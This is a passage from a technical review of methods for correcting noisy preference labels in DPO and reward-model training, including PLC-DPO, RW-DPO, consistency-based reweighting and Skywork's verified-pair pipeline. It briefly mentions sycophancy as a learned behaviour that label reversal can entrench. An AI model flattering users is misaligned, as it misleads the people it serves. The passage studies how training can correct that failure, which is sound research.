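A model that uses its own margin to correct labels can reverse the correct labels it most needs to learn from. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labeled pairs of answers to health questions. The more confident answer is better in 900 of them, and the more cautious answer is better in the other 100. The model first learns to prefer confident answers, so its margin is negative on those 100 pairs. If it reverses their labels, all 1,000 pairs favor confidence, and none are left to teach it when to be cautious.

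Reversing labels based on the model's own predictions is self-confirming, because training on the new labels strengthens those predictions. This is most dangerous when the original label is meant to correct something the model has learned, such as sycophancy. Discarding or softening such a pair removes or weakens the correction, but reversing it reinforces the unwanted behavior.

PLC-DPO has several safeguards. It starts with a period of ordinary DPO so that the policy can learn before the method uses it to judge labels. A confidence check limits correction when the evidence is weak. The method also prevents the policy from lowering its loss by changing a pair's classification within the same update, though the next update uses the changed margin. Without the first two safeguards, the method performed worse than ordinary DPO.

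An initial period of ordinary DPO mainly protects against early, unstable judgments. Models tend to learn common patterns first, so a longer initial period may make a model more confident in a bias that runs through the data. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, extending this period from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.734. Because those labels were reversed deliberately, the test doesn't show what would happen to correct labels that contradict a common pattern.

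Cho and colleagues also compared PLC-DPO's judgments with those of a separate reward model on 8,000 pairs without planted flips. The flipped weight predicted whether the reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This is better evidence because the reward model was not used in training. However, the same reward model was used to calculate most of the win rates, and both models may be biased toward longer or more confident answers.

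RW-DPO depends on a good starting point too. Reversing every label and replacing each w with 1 − w leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. The penalty favors trusting labels, but the initial DPO fit largely determines which solution the method finds. Luo and colleagues simulated annotators whose errors were tied to an irrelevant feature. With 10% of labels wrong, RW-DPO's learned preference direction was off by 14 degrees and DPO's by 16. With 40% wrong, both were off by about 58 degrees. None of the methods they tried recovered the true direction.

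Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and learn weights that make the policy's preferences agree on the original and reworded prompts. The method is based on a proof that suitable weights could cancel the effect of flipped labels without reversing any. If 90% of people prefer a response but only 74% of the noisy labels mark it as preferred, those labels need about 3.2 times the weight of the others. Developers don't know the true share, so the method uses consistency between the two prompts in place of checked labels.

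Checking whether a model's preferences are consistent across two versions of a prompt can expose those that depend on accidental wording, but not a stable bias. A model that always ranks the longer answer higher will do so for both versions. The method also derives some of its targets from the policy's own margins, so it isn't fully independent of the preferences it is meant to check.

Outside information is a stronger safeguard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how Skywork AI uses a reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to check next. Annotators first verify a small set of pairs, using a search engine to check factual claims and running code to see if it works. When the reward model gets one of these pairs wrong, the process finds up to eight similar, unverified pairs. Several language models then label them, using verified examples as a guide.

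After eight rounds, the team used the best reward model and another trained only on human-verified pairs to automatically filter a much larger collection of 40 million pairs, keeping 26 million. Liu and colleagues report that their best Qwen-based model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The strongest earlier open model they list, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The larger dataset explains part of that gain. The automatic stage can repeat a bias that the first stage missed, but people have checked some of the labels it relies on.

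Developers could test for self-confirmation by adding correctly labeled pairs that contradict a known bias, such as pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one or honestly corrects a user's mistake. If a method reverses many of these labels, it is reinforcing the bias. Developers could also exempt labels that implement a deliberate policy.

### Why two reversal tests disagree

Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by reversing the 20% of labels in Anthropic's data that other reward models' scores contradicted most strongly. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a cleaner dataset, and this did not improve DPO. The 1 − 2p rule explains much of the difference.

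If we again assume that GPT-4's verdicts are correct, and that its agreement with the labels rises steadily between the three measured groups, about 68% of the labels in the bottom fifth of Anthropic's data would be wrong. Reversing all the labels in that fifth would give a signal of 0.37. In the bottom two fifths, about 56% would be wrong, and the signal would be only 0.12. Reversing twice as many pairs would therefore bring less total benefit, because many of the additional labels are right.

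Reversal does much more harm in a cleaner dataset. If 10% of the labels are wrong, reversing the hardest 40% of pairs gives that group a signal of −0.5, even if it contains every error.

The effect of reversing labels may also depend on the type of model. A reward model only has to learn which response is better, but a DPO policy also has to write answers. If both responses are poor, reversing the label may help a reward model rank them without teaching the policy to write anything good. This could help explain why reversal lowered the quality of DPO models on Anthropic's data in Yeh and Li's tests, even though they flagged the pairs with a similar group of reward models.

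That explanation is incomplete, because *RLTHF* improved DPO's win rate by reversing labels in the same data. The two studies used different reward models and judges, which may account for the difference.
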